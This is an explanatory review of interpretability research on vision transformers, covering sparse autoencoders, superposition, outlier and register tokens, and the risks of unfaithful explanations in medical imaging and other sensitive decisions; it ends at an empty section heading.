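# Interpreting vision transformers for trustworthy use in sensitive decisions

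## What is inside a vision transformer that can be interpreted?

A vision transformer is a neural network that converts an image into vectors (lists of numbers) and uses them to compute an answer, such as a category or a risk score. People use these models to sort medical images, filter uploads and guess at people's feelings. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the model, called parameters, until its answers are right on many examples. The rules it uses to distinguish a smile from a grimace come from this process rather than from an engineer, and nobody can read them directly from the parameters. Interpretability research tries to work out what the trained model computes between image and answer.

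Researchers can try to interpret the weights a vision transformer uses to mix information between parts of the image, the vectors it holds for each part, the individual numbers in those vectors, or directions that combine many of those numbers. Much recent work interprets directions, and following one image through the model shows why.

### One image, start to finish

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design for processing text, to images with as few changes as possible. Their smallest model, ViT-Base, cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches (14 rows of 14), each 16 pixels wide. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch consists of 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to produce a token, the vector that represents the patch from then on. A token also has 768 entries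 in ViT-Base, and more in the larger models.

The token does not yet record where its patch was in the image, so the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to that place in the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, places close together had similar embeddings, as did places in the same row or column. The model had learned the layout of the grid from the data alone. The model also adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens to collect information about the whole image. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image and does not correspond to any place in it.

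The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. The first is self-attention, which mixes information between tokens. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens and turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. It then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the sum to the information passed on for the first token. For example, the token over an eye might have weight 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on the mouth and 0.1 on a corner of the background, with almost none elsewhere. Each layer of ViT-Base does this twelve times in parallel, with different learned matrices, and combines the results. The second step is a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

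Neither step replaces the token. If z is the token's vector when it enters the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling before each step,

z′ = z + attention(z)

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

and z″ goes on to the next layer. This running total is the residual stream. McCormick (2025) likens it to an assembly line, where each component reads from the stream and adds something back on. Whatever one layer passes to a later one travels in it, which makes it the usual place to look for what the model has represented.

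After the last layer, the class token goes to an output stage, often a single matrix that produces one score per category. The class token starts out identical for every image, so any information in it that distinguishes a chest X-ray from a cat must have come from the patch tokens through attention.

Convolutional networks, the older standard for images, compute each layer's output from small neighbourhoods of the previous layer. A vision transformer has no such restriction, so a token keeps its position in the grid but can hold information from anywhere in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance between the tokens that each attention head mixes. They found that even in the lowest layers, some heads mixed tokens across most of the image, while others stayed local.

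### CLIP and DINO

Many of the experiments on the inside of vision transformers use models from two families, and neither family learned from hand-written category labels.

OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text, collected from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). It consists of two networks trained together, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step used 32,768 real pairs, whose images and texts could also be combined into about a billion false pairs. Training pushed the two vectors of each real pair to point the same way and those of the false pairs apart. To classify an image, a user writes a short caption for each category and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP matched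 the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known convolutional network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 had trained. Three of the eight original CLIP image networks are vision transformers.

DINO, from Meta (then Facebook), learned from images alone. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained a student network to match the output of a teacher network of the same design, with both given crops of the same picture. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to produce from a dog's ear roughly what the teacher produces from most of the dog. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent the networks from matching by simply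 giving the same output for every image. One keeps any single value in the output from dominating, and the other keeps the values from becoming uniform. The training loss is computed from the class token's output, although training uses no class labels. Caron and colleagues found that the class token's attention in the last layer traced the outlines of objects, even though no outlines were marked in the training images.

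Two successors scaled up the method. *DINOv2* (2023) trained on a curated collection named LVD-142M. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) went from DINOv2's 1.1 billion parameters to 6.7 billion, and drew 1,689 million images from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. It found that with long training, accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising, but accuracy at segmenting objects patch by patch fell after about 200,000 steps, and the patch tokens grew more and more like the class token. To counter this, it introduced Gram anchoring, which penalises the model when the similarities between its patch tokens drift away from those in an earlier copy of itself. The problem matters for anyone who reads patch tokens, because it shows that how well a token describes its own patch depends on training and is not guaranteed by the architecture.

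### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious thing to interpret is a neuron, a single number inside the network that changes with the input. Some neurons are easy to interpret. *Zoom In*, an essay on the convolutional network InceptionV1, describes neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and gives seven lines of evidence for this. It also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. This neuron responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than to some subtle likeness between cats and cars.

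Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 pairs of meanings. Vision transformers also have polysemantic neurons. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, show a neuron in CLIP that fires for objects ranging from cellphones to rulers.

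The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than the network has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

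Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each neighbouring feature. This does little harm as long as neighbouring features rarely occur together and the network can filter out small values. Real models have many more dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

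Elhage and colleagues point out that if we apply an invertible transformation, such as a rotation, to every vector in the residual stream and undo it in the weights that read those vectors, the model gives the same answers even though every coordinate has changed. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate of a token's residual stream vector to mean anything by itself.

They showed that superposition happens in small artificial networks, but thought it very unclear what carries over to real ones. Superposition depends on features being rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing space, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. In a medical model, a feature can be both rare and safety-critical, since the sign of a dangerous disease may appear in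 very few scans.

### Sparse autoencoders

If meanings lie along directions, and there are more directions than coordinates, we need a way to find those directions. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite the model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. It does not change the model. The method first drew wide attention in language models, when Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a 512-neuron layer of a small language model into more than 4,000 features.

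Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the standard form for vision transformers. Let x be one token's vector from the residual stream. The encoder computes a much longer list f, the decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original, and training minimises a loss:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

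E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Each column of D is a learned direction, called a "feature" from here on. The activation fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present in this token. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the total activation, and λ sets its weight. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an SAE trained on CLIP turns the 768 numbers of each token into 49,152 activations, nearly all of which should be zero for any one token.

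If the vector is (3, 3) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), all of length one, the SAE can represent the vector in two ways. It can use 3 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, with no error and a penalty of 6λ, or 4.24 times the third, with no error apart from rounding and a penalty of 4.24λ. Training therefore favours the single direction. The directions need equal lengths because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty by doubling a direction's length. If the third direction stands for "bird" and the other two for accidental mixtures, researchers want this result, but the same pressure can fuse two separate concepts that nearly always appear together.

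Two variants appear often in the literature. A TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the K largest activations, so the researcher sets the sparsity directly. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the vector using only the features in that group.

Pach and colleagues tested whether features are narrower than neurons. They scored each unit by how much the images that activate it resemble one another, using DINOv2 to measure resemblance. Across five stages of a large CLIP model, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best feature of an SAE with no more features than the layer had neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the stage and the variant. In the last layer, the advantage over the original neurons extended beyond the best feature to about 90 per cent of the features in an equally wide SAE. When people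 were asked which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, their choice matched the score in 82.8 per cent of cases. The score measures resemblance between whole images, so it does not identify what in those images activates the feature.

### How a feature gets its name

After training, a feature is a column of numbers with an index. Researchers usually label it by running many images through the model and looking for what the images that activate it most strongly have in common. Lim and colleagues keep a set of these reference images for every feature and measure how varied their category labels are. A feature whose reference images all belong to one category probably represents something specific, while a wide spread of categories can mean a shared style, or nothing that anyone can name. One of their features responds to the printed word "milk".

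The procedure can correct a hasty interpretation. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that fires on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They searched DINOv2 for a counterpart and found a feature that also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps. They would have mislabeled the feature if they had looked only at the pictures they had chosen themselves.

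Because the SAE works token by token, researchers can also overlay a feature's activations on the image, brightening the patches where the feature is strong. This activation map often looks convincing, as when a feature for hens lights up on the hen. But the bright patches may not be what caused the feature to fire, because attention in earlier layers has already moved information between tokens.

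### Sensitive domains and audits

A domain is sensitive if a model's output can change how someone treats a particular person, or if the images themselves are private or distressing. Examples include diagnosis, moderating abusive uploads and reading emotion from faces. Researchers already apply general-purpose vision models and their training methods to medical images. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of cancer tissue, uses the DINO training method with Gram anchoring, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) tests DINOv3, a model trained on Instagram pictures, on ultrasound scans.

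An audit is a documented examination of one model used for one kind of sensitive decision. The auditor, who is accountable for the verdict, tries to establish what the model's decisions depend on and whether that is acceptable evidence for them.

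## Why does a wrong explanation matter in a consequential decision?

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can kill a patient if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A classifier that learns from hospital X-rays can therefore score well on pneumothorax by detecting tubes, but doctors have already diagnosed the patients who have them.

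*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports strong signs of this in a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that predates vision transformers. The model was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and scored the two groups separately. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80 per cent of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, the overall figure mainly described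 patients who were already being treated.

Separate scores reveal a weakness only if someone thinks to separate the groups, and they do not show its cause. The same paper describes a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 that found 98.1 per cent of all fractures but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones. This is probably because subtle fractures are hard to see, and training on more of them might help. But more X-rays from the same wards would not fix a model that looks for tubes. Unlike an accuracy score, a correct explanation can distinguish these two situations.

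Networks have changed since 2019, but average accuracy still hides failures. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that take both images and text can have their performance collapse on particular findings. The main result also held on a pneumothorax dataset in which a radiologist outlined every collapsed lung, so poor labels are unlikely to explain it.

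### Three harms

An explanation here is a claim about what a model's output depends on, and it is faithful if it matches what the model computes. An unfaithful explanation can do harm by leading people to approve a bad model, reject a good one, or repair the wrong thing.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warned that a regulator could approve a model like theirs based on its overall result. A wrong explanation would make that easier. Suppose reviewers look at a heat map, which colours each part of the X-ray by how much it seems to have contributed to the model's answer. The map highlights the side of the chest with the collapsed lung, so the reviewers conclude that the model has found the trapped air, and they approve it. But the chest drain runs through the same region, so the map could look the same if the model had detected only the drain.

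A well-known accusation against COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, rested on a doubtful explanation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin (2018) replies in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the linear model gave weight to race only because it fitted the scores poorly. The case doesn't show a good model being rejected, however, because Rudin has many other criticisms of COMPAS.

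A wrong explanation could lead an auditor to reject an image model for a flaw it doesn't have. In a hypothetical example, an auditor sees that a feature in a skin cancer model activates at a corner of the photograph, concludes that the model relies on the background, and rejects it. In fact, attention had moved information about the mole into the token at that corner, and the model was using that information.

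Chest drains also show how a wrong explanation could easily lead to the wrong repair. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) linked this gap to drains, which were not equally common among the men and women in the data. The gap was significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers balanced the data by drains (p > 0.1). A developer who blamed anatomy, or a shortage of images of one sex, might spend months collecting more images. If those had the same imbalance of drains, much of the gap would probably remain. The result also strengthens the case that such classifiers use the drain. The two AUC figures alone could not establish this, because cases with drains may also be easier to classify or better labelled.

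### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin concludes from cases like COMPAS that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read directly instead of explaining black boxes. The explanations she criticizes are second models that imitate the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so every explanation of this kind is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of cases is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and nothing marks which cases those are. Even when the two agree, the imitation may reach its answer from different inputs. Heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

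Rudin rejects the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate than interpretable models, and she has good evidence for tabular data. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data and make much larger gains.

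The columns in these tables already hold meaningful quantities, such as a person's age. An interpretable image model first has to build such quantities from pixels, which mean nothing individually. The main attempt at this is the concept bottleneck model, which scores an image on a list of named concepts and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone.

Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, measured how much accuracy a vision transformer loses this way. They compared a plain transformer, a strict bottleneck built on top of it, and their own design, which relaxes the bottleneck. The table gives the percentage of images each classified correctly.

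| Images | Plain transformer | Strict bottleneck | Relaxed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 99.13 | 93.61 | 99.05 |
| Lung CT scans (Covid19-CT) | 81.62 | 79.75 | 81.37 |
| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 97.05 | 94.97 | 96.96 |
| Retinal scans (OCT2017) | 99.70 | 97.50 | 99.50 |

The strict bottleneck lost between 1.9 and 5.5 percentage points. Small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels also reduced its accuracy on blood cells to 75.63 per cent, compared with 92.65 per cent for the relaxed design. The relaxed design makes the concepts steadier by adding random noise to the input and removing it with a diffusion model before computing them.

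The relaxed design lost at most a quarter of a point, but it pays for this in another way. Let f be the transformer's vector for an image and W the matrix that turns it into concept scores Wf. The last layer receives both f and Wf, and computes the diagnosis as

scores = Af + B(Wf) = (A + BW)f

where A and B are learned matrices. The right-hand side contains only the original vector. Whatever the last layer does with the named concepts, it could do without them, and information that no concept captures can reach the diagnosis through A. It is no surprise, then, that the accuracy is almost that of the plain transformer. The concepts do have some influence, since in several examples Hu and colleagues changed a concept score by hand and the diagnosis changed with it. But a list of the concepts with the largest weights is not a full account of the decision. The names are also open to doubt, because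 the system learned to score its concepts without any images that people had labelled with them.

A strict bottleneck prevents the model from bypassing the concepts, but its predictions and explanations then depend on which concepts were chosen. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) uses 11 concepts and six diagnoses, and a single radiologist set the links between them. The next step it proposes is for radiologists to formally evaluate the explanations.

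Rudin's advice has a drawback for images that it does not have for predicting rearrest, and the designs that reduce this drawback need the same scrutiny as a black box. Her point that an imitation of a model can differ from the original still applies to sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's vectors only approximately. But a researcher with access to a vision transformer can switch off a feature inside it and observe the effect on its answer, while ProPublica had no access to the inside of COMPAS to check whether race mattered.

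### Validation in place of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce justified trust in decisions about individual patients. They want rigorous validation on data from both the hospital that supplied the training images and elsewhere, and they warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

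*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals need not choose between thorough validation and explanations, since they can demand both. Explanations can also make some trials unnecessary, because developers can discard a clinically implausible model before it is used on patients. However, the paper concedes much of the case against relying on explanations for images. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor recognises a kidney but cannot tell whether the model did too. An explanation based on a health record is easier to check, because a high glucose value means the same thing to everyone.

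A test on chest X-rays supports Ghassemi's position on individual cases. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on American data, then examined 303,768 decisions by each model at the original hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For every decision, they measured how much the heat map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this measure separated correct positive findings from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the transformer's maps scored between 0.52 and 0.54 at the three sites. The transformer's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the decision threshold, reached 0.66 at the original hospital.

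Combining the maps with the model's confidence hardly improved error detection, and in one case made it worse. At the original hospital, the DenseNet's predictions were slightly more often wrong when its maps were more concentrated. In Hanoi they were more often right, so an error detector tuned at the original hospital wrongly treated concentrated maps as a sign of error there. The study reduces each map to a single number about location, which is a crude summary. Its results therefore count against the habit of checking whether the model "looked in the right place", but leave open whether a tested causal explanation would do better.

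At the threshold chosen on the original data, the transformer flagged none of the 121 Stanford X-rays that showed oedema (fluid in the lungs). This failure was also found during the study's validation, and finding it did not require a map.

But validation can miss this problem unless the testers know which cases to score separately. If 80 per cent of the pneumothoraces at a second hospital also have drains, a new test there will give the same reassuring average as the old one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for such subgroups inside the model. They took the vectors that the network computes just before its final answer, grouped them automatically by similarity, and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains were present in 17 per cent of the high-error group and 84 per cent of the low-error group. A person still had to look at the groups and recognise the tubes, and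 the same procedure found nothing useful in a collection of bone X-rays. The method can suggest a subgroup that the model handles badly, and scoring that subgroup separately can then confirm it.

Ghassemi does not seem to object to this use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on one of her talks, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The dispute is over explanations that a doctor sees next to a single patient's scan.

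### Do people decide better with explanations?

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, 88 per cent of whom agreed that it is important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

In the most encouraging recent trial, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw each image with only the system's diagnosis, and later with a written reason and the relevant region as well. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles) rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20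 and stayed the same for 22. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images again. Among the 25 dermatologists whose eye movements the team recorded with a dedicated device, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant.

In other studies, most of the benefit comes from the model's diagnosis, and the explanation adds little. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* In one of them, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction and 88.5 per cent when a heat map was added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. When the explanation led surgeons to change a decision, the change was for the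 worse 31 per cent of the time. When Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) put heat maps into a working emergency department, the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses at all.

An average can also hide opposite effects, because an explanation that makes people follow the model more often helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured the two cases separately and found that written explanations made people more compliant without making them better at spotting errors. The share of people who followed correct advice rose from 69.9 per cent without explanations to 74.6 per cent with them. When the advice was wrong, 40.0 per cent overrode it without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

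Doctors who consult language models show a more extreme version of this. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 physicians answered 82.6 per cent of questions correctly with a model's help and 70.8 per cent without. When the physician was wrong and the model right, physicians adopted the model's answer 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent with one. When the physician was right and the model wrong, they resisted the model's answer 92 per cent of the time without a citation and 35 per cent with one. The comparison sorts answers by whether they had a citation, so part of the difference may come from the questions. Even so, physicians seem to have trusted the citations instead of using them to check the answers.

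Explanations do not protect people from a biased model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an earlier study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports a small result that points the other way. Clinicians who judged genetic syndromes from faces lost somewhat more confidence after a wrong prediction if they also saw an explanation, though the margins of error were large.

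Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies. Of the 33 that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two of the six found that they did, and two others found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. Most of the 51 studies are weak, with a median of ten clinicians.

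Both of the positive safety results came from designs that make doctors compare evidence or cases. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of a heat map. The studies involved only 10 and 16 clinicians, so the results are promising but not conclusive. The format of an explanation also matters in other ways. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier work in which radiologists did better with explanations of the particular image than with typical examples of a diagnosis, and were largely unaware that the format had influenced them.

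Most of this evidence comes from clinicians. Content moderators may have less time to question an explanation, because they make faster decisions about far more images, but this is a guess and needs its own trials. A convincing picture can mislead an auditor just as it misleads a doctor, but an auditor has more time to test it because no patient is waiting. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model relies on chest drains can erase the drains from a few hundred X-rays and see whether the model's scores fall.

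## Why is the place where a feature fires not the reason it fires?

To erase the right part of an image, auditors need to know which part a feature responds to. The activation map shows where the feature fires, but this may be the wrong spot, because self-attention can give a token over a bare wall information about a dog on the other side of the picture.

### How a background token picks up the object

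Suppose that a direction d in the residual stream represents "dog". The early layers build it up to strength 5 in a token over the dog, while the tokens over the wall have none. In the next layer, the class token attends to the dog token with weight 0.5 and gains 2.5 units of d. One layer later, a wall token attends to the class token with weight 0.4 and gains 1 unit. (The learned value matrices would change these numbers.) The SAE's "dog" feature then fires on the wall token, so the activation map highlights a patch of wall even though the signal came from the dog's pixels.

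This can happen in layer after layer. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, analyse a simplified transformer with only attention and the running total. Each layer updates the vector hᵢ of patch token i as

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + aᵢ_C h_C + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ hⱼ

where h_C is the class token, the a's are attention weights, and the sum runs over the patch tokens. They prove that if every patch token gives the class token a weight of at least ε in every layer, and the class token keeps its direction, the relative distance between the patch tokens and the class token shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ε/2 per layer. With ε = 0.2, at most 28 per cent of the distance remains after 12 layers.

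They then looked for the same process in a large DINOv2 model, using 100 photographs. They selected the background tokens that received more of the class token's attention in the last layer than any token over an object. Around layers 13 to 15, these tokens attended unusually strongly to the class token, with an attention weight that peaked at 0.40. Their norms (the lengths of their vectors) rose sharply around layer 17, and the class token began attending heavily to them around layers 18 to 20.

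The order of events does not prove causation, so Ma and colleagues capped the weight that patch tokens could give the class token. Lower caps produced smaller norms. When they fully blocked this direct route from the class token, the average norm of the selected tokens fell by 76.3 per cent, from 523 to 124, and the class token's attention to them fell by about 60 per cent. Ordinary background tokens had norms of about 50, so the direct route accounts for most, but not all, of the excess.

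### Features with no place at all

An SAE can also process the class token, which does not represent any particular patch. When a feature fires there, researchers can list the images that activate it most, but the activation does not show where in those images the evidence lies. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, describe a class-token feature for green images. They had to trace its activation back to the input to show that it drew on green regions across the whole scene.

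Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, locate such features indirectly. They train one SAE on the class token or final image vector and another on the patch tokens, then learn a sparse matrix that predicts the image-level features from the patch-level ones. A "street" feature might then break down into features for cars and crosswalks, each with its own map. The matrix recovered known links between animals or objects and their parts better than simple co-occurrence did. But it approximates the image-level features without following the model's own computation, and it relies on the activation maps of patch features, which may themselves mark the wrong place.

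### The "three" feature

Features on patch tokens can be just as hard to interpret from their location. Kim and colleagues found one in layer 22 of a CLIP model whose strongest activations fell on seemingly arbitrary patches. They traced these activations back to three round objects in the first image, two dogs and a person in the second, and the digit 3 on a ball in the third, and named the feature "three". No single patch of the first two images contains all three items, so the model has to combine information from several patches, and the token that holds the result need not be at any of them.

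A non-localised feature is one whose strongest activations lie away from the image evidence that drives them. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) estimated how common these features are in CLIP ViT-L/14, a large model with 14-pixel patches. They reviewed the first 100 SAE features of each layer by hand, comparing each feature's most active patches with those identified by a tracing method as driving the activation. Non-localised features were scarce before layer 9, and the few found there were all class-token features. Their share rose in later layers and peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22.

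The 14 per cent figure comes from the first 100 features in the layer, not a random sample. The SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested groups usually put the most general features first, so the sample may contain too many broad concepts like "three". Even if the sample had been random, the share in the whole layer could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 22 per cent. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the judging is subjective, and any error in the tracing method would carry over into the count. The rise with depth is more believable than the exact figure because it fits what attention does.

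### Outlier tokens

Background tokens puzzled researchers before anyone trained SAEs on them. DINO's features worked well with LOST, a method for finding objects without labels, but DINOv2's did not. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found isolated bright spots in the background of DINOv2's attention maps, at tokens with roughly ten times the usual norm. In the largest model, 2.37 per cent of patch tokens had a norm above 150, while most of the others were below 100.

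These outlier tokens appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as patches of plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to test what information the tokens contained. The linear models predicted a token's position in the grid with 41.7 per cent accuracy from ordinary tokens, but only 22.8 per cent from outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But in identifying the type of aircraft in a picture from one token, accuracy was 17.1 per cent with an ordinary token, 79.1 per cent with an outlier and 87.3 per cent with the class token. They concluded that the vision transformer reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

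Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, showed that the locations of outliers are arbitrary. In a CLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in one layer seemed to drive the formation of outliers. When the researchers copied the highest activations of a small set of such neurons to a patch of their choice and set them to zero everywhere else, the outlier appeared at that patch. The model needs the information in the outliers, but it hardly matters where that information is. Moving the outliers into an extra blank token outside the image left the model's ImageNet accuracy at 71.3 per cent, while switching the neurons off cut accuracy by about 20 per cent.

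In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on outliers and concluded instead that they mostly carry texture and background. This is weak evidence against the earlier result. They used the smallest DINOv2 model, where Darcet and colleagues had found no outliers, and treated the 2.37 per cent of tokens with the highest norms as outliers. They also labelled the features by having a model describe the patches where they fired, so a feature that fires on a wall would look like a wall feature whatever information it carries.

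### What registers changed

Darcet and colleagues proposed training models with registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch and give the model somewhere else to store information about the whole image. The high norms disappeared, and LOST's success rate with DINOv2 on one set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this work on more models. It confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 but also found outliers in some small models, so size alone does not explain them. In the large DINOv2, it found bright spots in the attention maps without high norms at the output. Ma and colleagues found high norms in that model one layer earlier, followed by a sharp drop in the last layer. This may explain the difference, and it shows that checking norms at a single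 layer can miss the problem.

Registers also leave much of the misplaced information where it was. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the object. It did so in 42.7 per cent of images for a standard vision transformer, 41.5 per cent for one with registers, and 68.4 per cent for a ResNet. When they trained a smaller transformer whose attention reached only nearby patches, the share rose from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, which supports the idea that long-range attention spreads the object's information into the background. But classification accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent, so long-range attention also helps the model classify images.

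A clean attention map can also mislead because it shows how attention is spread over the patches, even when the patches contribute little to what the class token receives. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) recomputed the output of the class token's last attention step using only the patch tokens. In small DINOv2 models with registers, the output hardly changed. In the largest, it had little in common with the original, because most of the information came from the registers. For one image with a tidy-looking map, the original and recomputed outputs had a cosine similarity of −0.009, so they were nearly perpendicular.

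### Shifting the image by one patch

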